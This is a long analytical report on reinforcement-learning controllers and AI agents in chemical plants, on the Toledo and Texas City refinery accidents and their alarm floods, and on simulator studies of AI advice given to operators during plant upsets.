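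The "factorial" part splits up the possible actions so that there are fewer to consider. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations of moves, but only 50 moves of a single valve. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a closely related algorithm that splits up the actions in this way. The algorithm learned a stable policy in a commercial simulator of an entire chemical process.

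Small policy changes also reduce the number of trials needed. Each new trial stays close to situations the program has already seen, so the old data remain useful and the program reuses them in every round. When Cui trained a simulated pendulum to swing upright, an older method without the penalty needed trials twice as long to perform equally well.

Training the controller on the water tanks took 30 trials of 200 moves each, or about four hours. In the first attempt, the controller received one set of readings per move and could not keep the level within five percentage points of the target. Four sets per move worked, probably because they showed which way the levels were heading. The controller then settled the level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop.

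The PID loop was a weak baseline because it used only the level of the bottom tank, and Takami and colleagues tuned it with a 1942 method known for causing overshoot. Even so, it stayed closer to the target once settled, averaging 29.96% compared with 31.36% for the learned controller.

Yokogawa still advertises the figure of 30 trials, which leaves out a lot of work. Engineers often tune reinforcement learning's own settings, such as η and γ, by trial and error. According to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which tests a remedy on the same simulated chemical process, this tuning takes up much of the time needed to set up a learning algorithm. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says that a typical project takes one to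 two years. Most of that time evidently goes on work other than the 30 trials.

### From the simulator to the column

The water-tank controller began with random moves on the real equipment. Nobody would allow that on a column full of flammable hydrocarbons. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Matsubara, 2020) explains that a policy can also get worse later in training, which could be dangerous on real equipment. Matsubara is one of the inventors of FKDPP.

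Yokogawa therefore trained the controller on a simulator, which it built from the plant's design information and, according to Sakura, its operating data. Engineers from both companies then checked the controller's behaviour against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it.

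For the next six months, the controller recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura says that this long human-in-the-loop period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the controller.

This stage only partly tested the controller on the real column. When an operator rejected a recommendation, nobody found out what it would have done. Operators were presumably most likely to reject the moves they found strangest, so those moves got the least testing. The six months also didn't cover a full year of weather.

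In January 2022, the team let the controller set the two valves directly. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed in service. The companies also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation.

Operators can switch off the controller, but they then have to go back to adjusting these valves by hand, because conventional automation had never managed them. (Some designs switch to a simpler automatic controller instead.) How much the switch helps therefore depends on how well operators can still do a task that the controller has done for most of the past four years.

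During the first 35 days, one member of the plant's staff received several calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the controller. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of watching its recommendations beforehand had not made it fully predictable.

An operator who telephones before pressing stop either wants advice or doubts that they have the authority to decide. On this column there was time to ask, since operators had previously left the valves alone for 15 minutes at a time. On a faster process, the call could take too long. A plant can avoid this problem by telling operators in advance that they may switch off the controller without asking, and that nobody will blame them if the controller turns out to have been right.

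### Four years of results

The first closed-loop run lasted from 17 January to 21 February 2022. For 840 hours, the controller ran without a manual takeover and the column made no off-specification product. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times.

The product quality is good evidence that the controller could do the job. The lack of takeovers is weaker evidence because it also depended on the operators' decisions. Some wanted to stop the controller, or at least considered it, but did not. They may have been right to wait, but the demonstration was meant to set a record, which makes it a poor test of how readily operators intervene.

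The controller then ran for most of the following year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. In a second release, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The 40% is measured against the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. The companies have not reported how much of the saving a modern APC system could have achieved.

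Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after the plant's maintenance shutdown. The 2023 release says the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later customer story says a new, more stable version began running in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the claim of robustness is much weaker, because engineers had updated the controller.

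Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems caused by the model. This is probably the best evidence in its favour, since a company is unlikely to keep using a controller that doesn't work for that long. But the evidence comes from only one column, where the controller had one slow and well-chosen task.

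Staff say they have learned from watching the controller, which can move both valves at once and sometimes does so in ways "humans would never think of". They also say it is 100% reliable. No controller is that reliable, and operators who believe it may be slow to notice when something goes wrong. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff want to reduce this to 2%, which they expect would lighten the operators' work further.

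### Several controllers in one gas plant

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling the algorithm as a service that runs on a small industrial computer beside the plant's equipment. A trained policy suits such a computer because most of the calculation is done during training, leaving very little for when the plant is running (*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, 2024). At the launch, Matsubara said the smaller number of trials had led to the commercial product (Yokogawa, 2023).

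The largest use announced so far is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), several learned controllers, which Yokogawa calls agents, directly run the removal of acid gases there. A liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then heats the amine to drive off these gases so it can be reused. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so poor control could endanger people as well as waste steam.

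Aramco and Yokogawa followed much the same order as at Yokkaichi. They trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the DCS so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that they also introduced the agents in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled its core process.

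Cook (2025), writing in Turbomachinery Magazine, reports 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, and less manual intervention. These are early figures, published while the companies were still evaluating the system in detail.

Several agents are harder to oversee than one. If one agent cuts the steam, the others respond to the effects, so an operator may struggle to tell which one began a change. Switching off the agent that looks responsible could also leave the rest running in conditions that were rare in their training. The operator therefore needs to know whether it is safe to switch off one agent alone or whether all of them must be switched off together. Staff can test this in advance by switching off one agent at a time on the simulator.

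Gopalakrishnan, whose job includes selling the technology, also thinks people will stay involved. He told Chemical Processing that a human is still needed to make sure such agents are not "going haywire". He used the phrase "human in the loop", but the agents at Fadhili run under closed-loop control.

### Agents for abnormal situations at Ruwais

The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili do routine work. Honeywell, a rival of Yokogawa, has a more ambitious aim for Experion Cognition, the control-system platform it introduced in June 2026. The platform's agents are meant to detect abnormal situations early and resolve them on the operator's behalf, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

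Honeywell demonstrated the platform at plastics maker Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. The companies call this a live proof of concept, so it went beyond simulation. They said it showed the potential to increase efficiency significantly and improve reliability, which is a much weaker claim than a measured improvement. Borouge plans further demonstrations and will assess whether to extend the technology across Ruwais and its plants elsewhere.

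Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, said that the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production". One demonstration is not yet enough evidence for that. Borouge also called it the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although a learned controller had by then been running the butadiene column for four years. Borouge's claim makes sense only if "operations" means the work of a control room rather than control of a single column.

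Honeywell says the platform makes both recommendations and automated decisions. An operator who receives a recommendation still has to form a view of the problem, at least in principle, while one who learns of an automated decision afterwards has to work out what data the agent used, what it did and whether it was right. To judge how much control operators have at Ruwais, an outsider would need to know which actions require approval and how long operators have to cancel the others.

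### What remains for the operator

| | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant | Ruwais complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Sets two valves that operators used to adjust by hand | Runs the core of the acid gas removal unit | Detects abnormal situations and acts to resolve them |
| What the operator still does | Watches the column, responds to alarms, can switch the controller off | Supervises several agents and intervenes less often | Supervises the agents, possibly over a larger part of the plant |
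| Stage | Routine use for more than four years | In service, with detailed evaluation continuing in late 2025 | Live proof of concept in June 2026 |
| Reported results | About 40% less steam than manual control | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Potential gains in efficiency and reliability |

The Yokkaichi controller relieves operators of a tedious job but leaves them responsible for handling problems. Experion Cognition would take over part of that responsibility, so it would affect human control more than the other two systems do. It also has the least public evidence to support it.

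Honeywell argues that the platform can expand an operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Yokogawa similarly said in its 2022 release that highly experienced operators no longer need to control the column by hand around the clock, and that software will eliminate differences in proficiency by suggesting settings.

Experienced operators are retiring, and Masataka Masutani, who managed production technology at JSR and later at ENEOS, said there was a shortage of people to replace them. A plant that cannot hire veterans will have inexperienced operators whether or not it buys the software. An agent that detects a problem before the first alarm could help these operators a great deal.

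Whether it also justifies giving them more equipment to watch depends on how often the agent fails. HSE's planning figure for an operator's response is one failure in ten. Suppose that a less experienced operator with a wider area, called in only when the agent has failed, fails half the time. If the agent resolves 99 of every 100 abnormal situations, one in 200 remains unresolved, which is far better than the experienced operator alone. If the agent resolves only 80 of every 100, one in ten remains unresolved, which is no better than the experienced operator alone.

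These numbers are invented, apart from HSE's, and they favor the agent. The example assumes that the agent never makes a normal situation worse. It also keeps the operator's failure rate at 50%, although Bainbridge's argument implies that the rate would rise as the agent took over the easier cases. A faulty level sensor could mislead the agent and the operator at the same time.

ENEOS's rule that AI must never be the only barrier offers some protection against this, depending on what the other barriers are. If a plant gives its operators more equipment to oversee because the agents are handling the upsets, the operators have less time for each alarm, and the alarms become a weaker backup for the agents. The plant could formally satisfy ENEOS's rule, with every alarm still installed, while relying almost entirely on the agents and the safety instrumented system.

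## Why do operators lose control during a refinery upset?

An upset is a disturbance that a plant's ordinary controls cannot correct, so its operators have to. On 20 September 2022, an upset at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, ended in a fire that killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute.

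The board operators could have prevented the fire by closing one valve from the control room, and that valve still worked. They didn't close it because they didn't know where the liquid was going, and alarms were arriving too fast for them to work it out.

### A small change the evening before

The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil into products. Vapour from the top condensed in an overhead drum, where water settled beneath naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid. The naphtha normally went to a hydrotreater, which removes sulphur, and to a gas plant, where it washed sulphur compounds out of gas that the refinery burned in its furnaces.

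At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September, a board operator partly closed the valve that let water out of the overhead drum, to send more water to another unit. The water level in the drum began to rise. The refinery had recently fitted a new level instrument to the drum. With it, water spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69%, instead of 100% as with the old one, and nobody had told the operators. An alarm sounded at 60% and the board operator acknowledged it. Just before midnight the reading levelled off at 69%, because water was now leaving with the naphtha.

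The water disturbed the gas plant, which pushed more liquid towards the hydrotreater. Pressure there rose until a relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m. After 7 a.m., a second relief valve began opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes. One field operator radioed that the pipe could not take much more.

At 7:48, field operators asked to bypass the shaking section. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started at 7:54 and nobody could reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small drain line broke off, and about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped. It did not ignite, probably because the field operators had quickly sprayed it with water. They understood the danger and knew what to do, but had to wait seven minutes for permission.

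### The shutdown that managers rejected

The refinery shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant, but kept the crude tower running. The bypass was only partial, so gas could still enter the gas plant's tower. This left an open path from that tower to the fuel gas drum, which mixes gas on its way to the furnaces.

The naphtha from the crude tower could now go only to storage, through a valve too small to cope with an upset. During the day shift, the pressure in the tower exceeded the setting of its lowest relief valve 11 times. The tower's high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours.

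Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the unit down or putting it on circulation, which means stopping the feed and keeping the oil already inside moving at a lower temperature. They decided to do neither. Their notes included an instruction to lower the furnace temperature, but the person who wrote an email summarising the meeting never sent that email. The night coordinator later told the CSB that he had never seen the refinery run like this and had no technical guidance on how to run it.

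After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that says when to shut down the crude tower or put it on circulation. According to the CSB, the procedure would have required one or the other before noon on the day of the fire. The owner wrote it with hindsight, but a refinery could have chosen its main trigger, a tower repeatedly reaching its relief pressure, in advance.

Some refinery procedures gave every qualified operator full authority to shut down an unsafe unit without waiting for the managers. But one board operator told the CSB that he saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" that the crew could bring under control. Such authority is of little use when operators don't recognise that a shutdown is needed.

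### Twenty-eight minutes to close a valve

One board operator normally ran this part of the refinery, but that night there were two. One had recently qualified and had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other had six years' experience. The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower, so operators learned to handle its upsets during real ones.

At 4:56 p.m., soon after the shift began, a board operator started cutting the supply of light crude because he thought there was too much of it with the hydrotreater down. Light crude had made up about a third of the feed, and within 15 minutes there was none. An automatic control sped up a pump to replace it with heavy crude. When the new mixture reached the tower, temperatures climbed and far more vapour went to the overhead drum. The drum's level rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes.

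The operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and shut down another unit. One of them noticed that the hydrotreater's feed drum was only 36% full and suggested storing naphtha there by sending it through the idle gas plant, and they opened the valve at 5:41.

At 1:30 p.m. the day shift had closed an isolation valve between the gas plant's tower and the feed drum. The night shift did not know this, and their plan would have been sensible if the valve had been open. With it closed, the naphtha filled the tower until it spilled into the gas bypass.

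| Time (p.m.) | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 5:41 | Naphtha starts flowing into the idle gas plant | Operators open the valve to relieve the overhead drum |
| 5:53 | The gas plant's tower is filling | Two high-level alarms sound; an operator hides them at 6:06 |
| 6:09 | Naphtha spills into the fuel gas drum | An alarm sounds at 6:10; an operator radios the field at 6:16 |
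| 6:20 | Liquid reaches the furnaces, which start to smoke | The coordinator orders a refinery shutdown at 6:27 |
| 6:32 | The brothers open small valves and drain liquid to the ground | One level reading drops to zero |
| 6:38 | They open a larger valve | The gas detector's alarm does not sound here |
| 6:46 | The vapour cloud ignites | |
| 7:04 | | An operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

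The operators could have kept naphtha out of the fuel gas drum by closing the valve within 28 minutes of opening it. The CSB thinks the tower would probably have overflowed even with the isolation valve open, but more slowly. The order to shut down the refinery at 6:27 cut the fuel to the furnaces but left the naphtha valve open.

### Why the brothers drained it onto the ground

When the field operators reported that liquid had risen past the top of the fuel gas drum's sight glass, a board operator told them to drain it as fast as they could. Draining vessels was routine. The liquid in this drum was usually a mixture of water and amine, which does not burn but can release toxic hydrogen sulphide, so the shift supervisor had the brothers keep breathing apparatus nearby. The CSB concludes that they may have thought they were draining this mixture, but nobody can be sure because both men died.

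The approved drains could not empty the drum. Naphtha was flowing towards it at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the meter's maximum reading. The drain to the flare system could remove about 9,800, and a fully open drain to the sewer about 15,600 more. The new owner later estimated that the valve feeding the gas plant could pass 30,000 barrels a day.

The refinery's general procedure prohibited workers from draining material to the ground. But the refinery had no procedure for a high level in this drum, so the brothers had to improvise. Without anyone in the control room knowing, they opened two small valves, then unbolted a cover from a larger one meant for maintenance.

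One of the small valves was on a level instrument, and opening it made the reading fall to zero. At 6:35 a board operator radioed that the level seemed to be coming down. A minute later a field operator replied that the sight glass still showed a high level. Shortly afterwards, a gas detector near the drum measured enough vapour to burn. Its horn sounded beside the drum, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, where the only warning was a number on a screen. The vapour cloud probably drifted to the crude tower's furnace and ignited there.

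### 3,712 alarms

The board position that covered these units received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. That is about 52 every ten minutes, or one every 12 seconds.

The CSB quotes the usual alarm limits from two industry documents. ISA 18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarm systems, recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, which the industry generally defines as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, gives limits for the period after a major upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and says that above 100, an operator is very likely to abandon the alarm system.

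These limits are for one operator, so the night shift's figures need dividing by two:

| Period on 20 September | Alarms per ten minutes | Per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 52 | 52 with the usual single operator |
| Night shift before the fire, quietest ten minutes | 24 | 12 |
| Night shift before the fire, busiest ten minutes | 281 | About 140 |
| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 102 | 51 |
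| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m., if each alarm had sounded only once | 27 | 14 |

Even in the quietest ten minutes of the night shift, each operator faced an alarm flood. Dividing the alarm count by two also understates each operator's workload, because two people at the same console have to keep track of what the other has dealt with.

The last row tests one of the CSB's proposed remedies, a deadband, which prevents an alarm from sounding again until the reading has moved a set distance back from the limit. The 765 alarms in those 75 minutes came from only 203 sources, and six of these produced almost half of the alarms, so a deadband would have reduced the repeats. The CSB concludes that such techniques would have made the flood more manageable, and these counts support that. But even without repeats, the operators would still have faced a flood, because so much of the refinery had problems.

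Another common technique is to suppress alarms from equipment that is shut down. At Toledo this could have made things worse by hiding alarms from the gas plant, which was supposed to be bypassed but was the source of the liquid. The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30 p.m., but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

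The alarm flood was probably not the only cause of the failure. An operator saw the tower's high-level alarms and deliberately hid them, which the system allowed for alarms that someone already knew about. He had just sent naphtha to the tower, so a rising level may not have surprised him. The CSB is right to say only that operators with a lighter workload "might have" found the source in time.

### How a monthly average hides a flood

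ISA 18.2 bases its targets on at least 30 days of data, and one per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours. A refinery could therefore have a single seven-hour alarm flood within one operator's shift and still meet the target for the month.

Toledo's own figures show how much a monthly average can hide a very bad day. On 19 September, the position received about nine alarms an hour and was in flood 0.7% of the time. On the 20th, including the hours after the fire, it received about 255 an hour and was in flood 69% of the time. If the other 29 days of September had been like the 19th, the month would have averaged about 18 alarms an hour, with 3% of the time in flood. In August, when the refinery was restarting equipment, the position averaged 15 alarms an hour and was in flood 4% of the time, which counted as "improving", the middle grade on BP's own scale. September would have missed the 1% target,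 as August did, but a manager could not have told from its averages that one crew had worked through a 12-hour flood.

The CSB asked the refinery to adopt EEMUA's limits for the period after an upset and to analyse individual alarm floods. The refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. It has also removed or revised alarms, which it says has greatly improved the crude tower's console. The CSB closed the request as acceptably completed in December 2024, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*.

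The CSB also asked the ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to its standard, covering their number, length, total alarms and peak rate. That request was still open in May 2025, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) on the ISA. The ISA had agreed to make the change and supplied a plan and timetable.

### Texas City: when the level reading is wrong

At Toledo, operators missed correct warnings among thousands of others. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the display misled the operator. The accident killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people.

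Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and filling a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. They usually filled it beyond the range of its level transmitter during a start-up, although the written procedure did not allow for this. The valve at the bottom of the tower was closed, so no liquid was leaving. A board operator opened the valve later, but the tower still overflowed through its relief valves into a drum that vented to the open air. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which ignited.

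The CSB's 2007 investigation of the accident found that a single board operator was running three units that day, and that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. It also found that the display showed the tower's liquid level below 10 feet and falling when it was about 158 feet.

Many level instruments do not measure height directly. They measure the weight or buoyancy of the liquid and assume a density:

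indicated level = actual level × (actual density / assumed density)

The level transmitter on the Texas City tower could track the liquid level only within its span. Once liquid covered the whole span, the reading depended on density alone. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading drifted down while the tower filled. Engineers had also calibrated the transmitter for the wrong density. One high-level alarm stayed on throughout the start-up, which made it easy to ignore, and an alarm on the vented drum never sounded.

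One of the two level instruments on Toledo's fuel gas drum had the same weakness. It was calibrated for a liquid with a density of 0.998 relative to water, but the naphtha's was about 0.67, so the instrument read 67% when completely covered and never reached its highest alarm. The other instrument used radar, which did not depend on density, and correctly showed that the liquid had reached the top of the measured range.

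Even an operator with no other alarms to deal with could have believed the Texas City display. Comparing the liquid going in with the liquid coming out would have been the best defence. After that accident, the CSB recommended a display that does this, but 17 years later Toledo still had none for the gas plant.

### Operator error or over-reliance on operators?

The operators at Toledo are easy to blame because, between them, they changed the crude mixture too quickly, sent naphtha into an idle unit, hid the tower's alarms and drained a vessel onto the ground. The CSB names the last of these actions in its formal statement of the cause. Operators had recovered from a similar overflow in 2019 by throttling back the naphtha before it reached the furnaces.

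But the 2019 overflow is also the best argument against treating operator error as the full explanation. It began when a board operator opened the same valve for the same reason, to relieve a full overhead drum. Replacing operators is unlikely to help when people put in the same position make the same choice twice. The refinery investigated in 2019, but acted only on a blockage in another part of the gas plant. Nobody followed up on the level instruments, which had given conflicting readings then too, one of 100% and the other of 65%.

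The accident was less a matter of bad luck than CSB chairperson Steve Owens made it sound when he said that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong" (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, 2024). In 2016, reviewers of the gas plant's design removed a planned automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high, because they thought the relief valve was enough. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting but could not stop liquid from leaving through the bypass.

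That control would probably have acted around the time of the high-level alarms, about 16 minutes before naphtha reached the fuel gas drum. It would not have solved the operators' original problem, because the overhead drum would have started filling again. They might have had to let the compressor trip or shut down the crude tower, which would have been expensive but much better than a fire.

The CSB therefore lists over-reliance on human intervention among the contributing causes. The refinery had counted on operators to respond to alarms as a safeguard, but had not checked whether they could do so during the kind of upset that would set off those alarms. It has since limited how far the naphtha valve can open and made the fuel gas drum drain automatically to the flare system, so operators no longer have to intervene by hand.

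More recent investigations have found similar weaknesses without an alarm flood. In June 2025, a furnace exploded at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, as staff were returning it to service. According to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), a process control engineer who had never done the task before opened the wrong valve. The screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, and opening one required no confirmation. Flammable gas flowed back into the lit furnace, which exploded six minutes later.

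All 11 of Shell's safeguards against this depended on people knowing and following the rules. The furnace's designer had supplied engineered protection, but Shell had not set it up for this step. The engineer sent the command through the safety instrumented system's own screen, so even a safety system can make a dangerous mistake easy.

A misaligned valve also contributed to a 2023 fire at a Marathon renewable diesel plant, according to Chemical Engineering's *CSB issues final investigation report on 2023 Marathon plant fire*. During start-up, the open valve let material bypass a heater, and a heater tube ruptured. One employee suffered severe burns.

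### What this means for learned controllers

Neither Toledo nor Texas City involved a learned controller, but some of the lessons also apply to plants that use one. No operator can deal with 52 alarms every ten minutes. The night shift still has to know which valves the day shift closed, and operators need clear shutdown limits set before an upset begins.

We can only infer how a learned controller would have changed the day at Toledo. It might have prevented the evening's upset by changing the crude mixture gradually. But the refinery was running in a state that even its coordinator had never seen, and the controller's training might not have included it either. In that case, operators would probably have switched it off. One board operator recalled that almost everything was in manual by the time the fuel gas drum was filling. At a plant like Yokkaichi, switching off the controller would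 add manual work during the flood.

A controller can also work as designed and still make an upset harder to manage. At Toledo, the automatic control on the heavy crude pump kept the total feed steady while the mixture changed abruptly. A learned controller rewarded for holding one level steady or saving steam could similarly push a problem into the next unit.

A learned controller that relied on Toledo's density-dependent instrument would have treated a full drum as two-thirds full. To prevent a repeat, the refinery added an alarm that sounds when the drum's two level instruments differ by more than 10%, which suggests that the liquid is a hydrocarbon. Before a learned controller goes into service, engineers could give it the same conflicting readings on a simulator and see whether it keeps filling the drum.

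## Does AI advice help operators handle an upset?

In simulator experiments, AI advice has helped people deal with a single fault more quickly, but it has made no clear difference during an alarm flood, when they need help most. At Toledo, for example, a program that traced the naphtha back to the open valve might have prevented the fire.

Operators at ENEOS accepted or rejected a learned controller's recommendations for six months, but mostly during routine operation. Evidence about upsets comes mainly from simulator studies, often with students acting as operators.

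### An adviser for a formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an AI adviser on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two groups of participants had the same displays, alarms and on-screen procedures, but one group also had a suggestion box. It showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and a shortened list of steps. The box blinked whenever the advice changed, and participants clicked to acknowledge it.

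Two programs produced the advice. The first, a dynamic influence diagram, is a probabilistic model of the plant that engineers build from physical equations and expert knowledge. It estimates how likely each possible fault is, then calculates an expected utility for each action:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | e)

The sum runs over the possible faults, h. P(h | e) is the probability of a fault given the evidence e, such as the current readings. U(a, h) scores how well action a would turn out if h were the real fault. The program recommends the action with the highest total.

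Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling, and the model assigns an 80% probability to a failed controller and 20% to a failed nitrogen supply. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand scores 100 for the first fault and 0 for the second, while switching to the backup supply scores 60 and 90. Weighted by probability, adjusting the valve scores 80 and switching supplies scores 66, so the advice is to adjust the valve. If a low flow reading then makes the two faults equally likely, the scores become 50 and 75, and the advice changes to switching supplies.

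When the operator is instructed to adjust a valve, a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, calculates how far to move it. In training, the program lost points in proportion to how far the plant's measurements were from their set points. Different versions specialise in different faults, and the influence diagram selects which one to use. As a safeguard, the box shows the exact number only if it falls within the range the diagram recommends. Otherwise it shows only the range.

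This check can catch an out-of-range number from the learned program, but not a wrong diagnosis. If a faulty sensor causes the diagram to identify the wrong fault, the operator gets the wrong procedure, and the diagram checks the number against the wrong range.

### Faster responses, similar outcomes

Each participant faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup started so slowly that the participant also had to slow a pump. The third was an alarm flood in which the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator repaired a cooling fault out in the plant.

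The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked, their pulse and skin response, and their answers to questionnaires. The group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms, set the controls closer to the values in the written procedure, and reported less workload. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and their failures had similar consequences. The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Eye tracking showed that this group looked mostly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, which may explain the lower score.

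The paper by Abbas and colleagues has several inconsistencies. They report 47 participants but groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. In their results, they report that the AI group had lower overall performance, but in their discussion they report that it was better. They also define overall performance by recovery time, on which the AI group did better. In the abstract and conclusion, they write that situation awareness rose, but their results show that it fell.

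Part of the problem is that situation awareness is hard to measure. One of the questionnaires, SART, asks people to rate ten things, such as how complex the situation was and how much attention they had to spare. The usual score is:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much attention the person has available. Abbas and colleagues published a formula that defines understanding as demand minus supply. If they calculated the score that way, a low value would suggest better awareness, not worse. A second measure, SPAM, was also lower in the AI group, but the researchers again averaged only a few ratings.

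Ratings like these partly measure confidence. In a more direct method, SAGAT, researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators for facts such as whether a valve is open. The formaldehyde experiment did not use SAGAT, so it can't show whether the AI group knew less about the state of the plant or just felt less sure of it.

### Why the alarm flood was different

Abbas and colleagues averaged each participant's results over the three scenarios. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the scenarios separately in a larger analysis, *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people for four groups and used data from 87. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus the AI adviser.

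The third and fourth groups are probably the two that Abbas and colleagues compared, since the two papers share some authors and used the same simulator, scenarios and data repository. If so, the papers describe the same participants differently. Abbas and colleagues call them non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering, while Amazu and colleagues call them junior process engineers, drawn from master's students in chemical engineering and some staff. By either description, few if any were experienced board operators.

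Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the adviser:

| Effect of adding AI advice | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Faster (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.15) |
| Recovery | Faster (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.39) |
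| Consequences for the plant | No difference | Less severe (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.28) |
| Share of participants who failed | No difference | No difference | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |

The gains in speed came from the two scenarios with few alarms. In the alarm flood, the only significant change was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms, which is not an improvement in itself. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. About seven more people would have had to fail in one group than in the other for the difference to stand out from chance.

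Advice may help less in the third scenario because the control-room operator cannot fix the fault. They have to keep adjusting the reactor while alarms distract them, and the AI adviser gives them one more thing to read. Abbas and colleagues found that participants had trouble following the adviser's numbers precisely during the flood of alarms.

Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models of who succeeded. For the alarm flood, the models gave these chances of success:

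| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the logistic regression ranks it first on the same data. This may be partly because the regression treats the groups as steps on a single scale, which favours a steady rise from the first group to the fourth. Amazu and colleagues conclude that prioritised alarms with paper procedures worked best in the flood. The evidence is stronger for the prioritised alarms than for the paper procedures. Fewer people failed with prioritised alarms (p = 0.034), but replacing paper with screens made no significant difference (p = 0.56). Even the first result comes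 from one of 31 tests on the same two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

### Predicting failure from the plant's own records

These models were built to test whether a plant's own logs could be used to predict that an operator was about to fail, without an eye tracker. The strongest predictors were the number of alarms and the scenario. How soon a participant first reacted did not help predict failure in either final model. So although faster reactions are one of the clearest benefits of the AI advice, they are a poor guide to whether it prevents failures.

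The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of test cases correctly, compared with about 72% for a model that always predicted success. It used the number of alarms over a whole scenario, including any that the failure itself had set off, so it was recognising failed runs afterwards, which is easier than warning an operator during the run.

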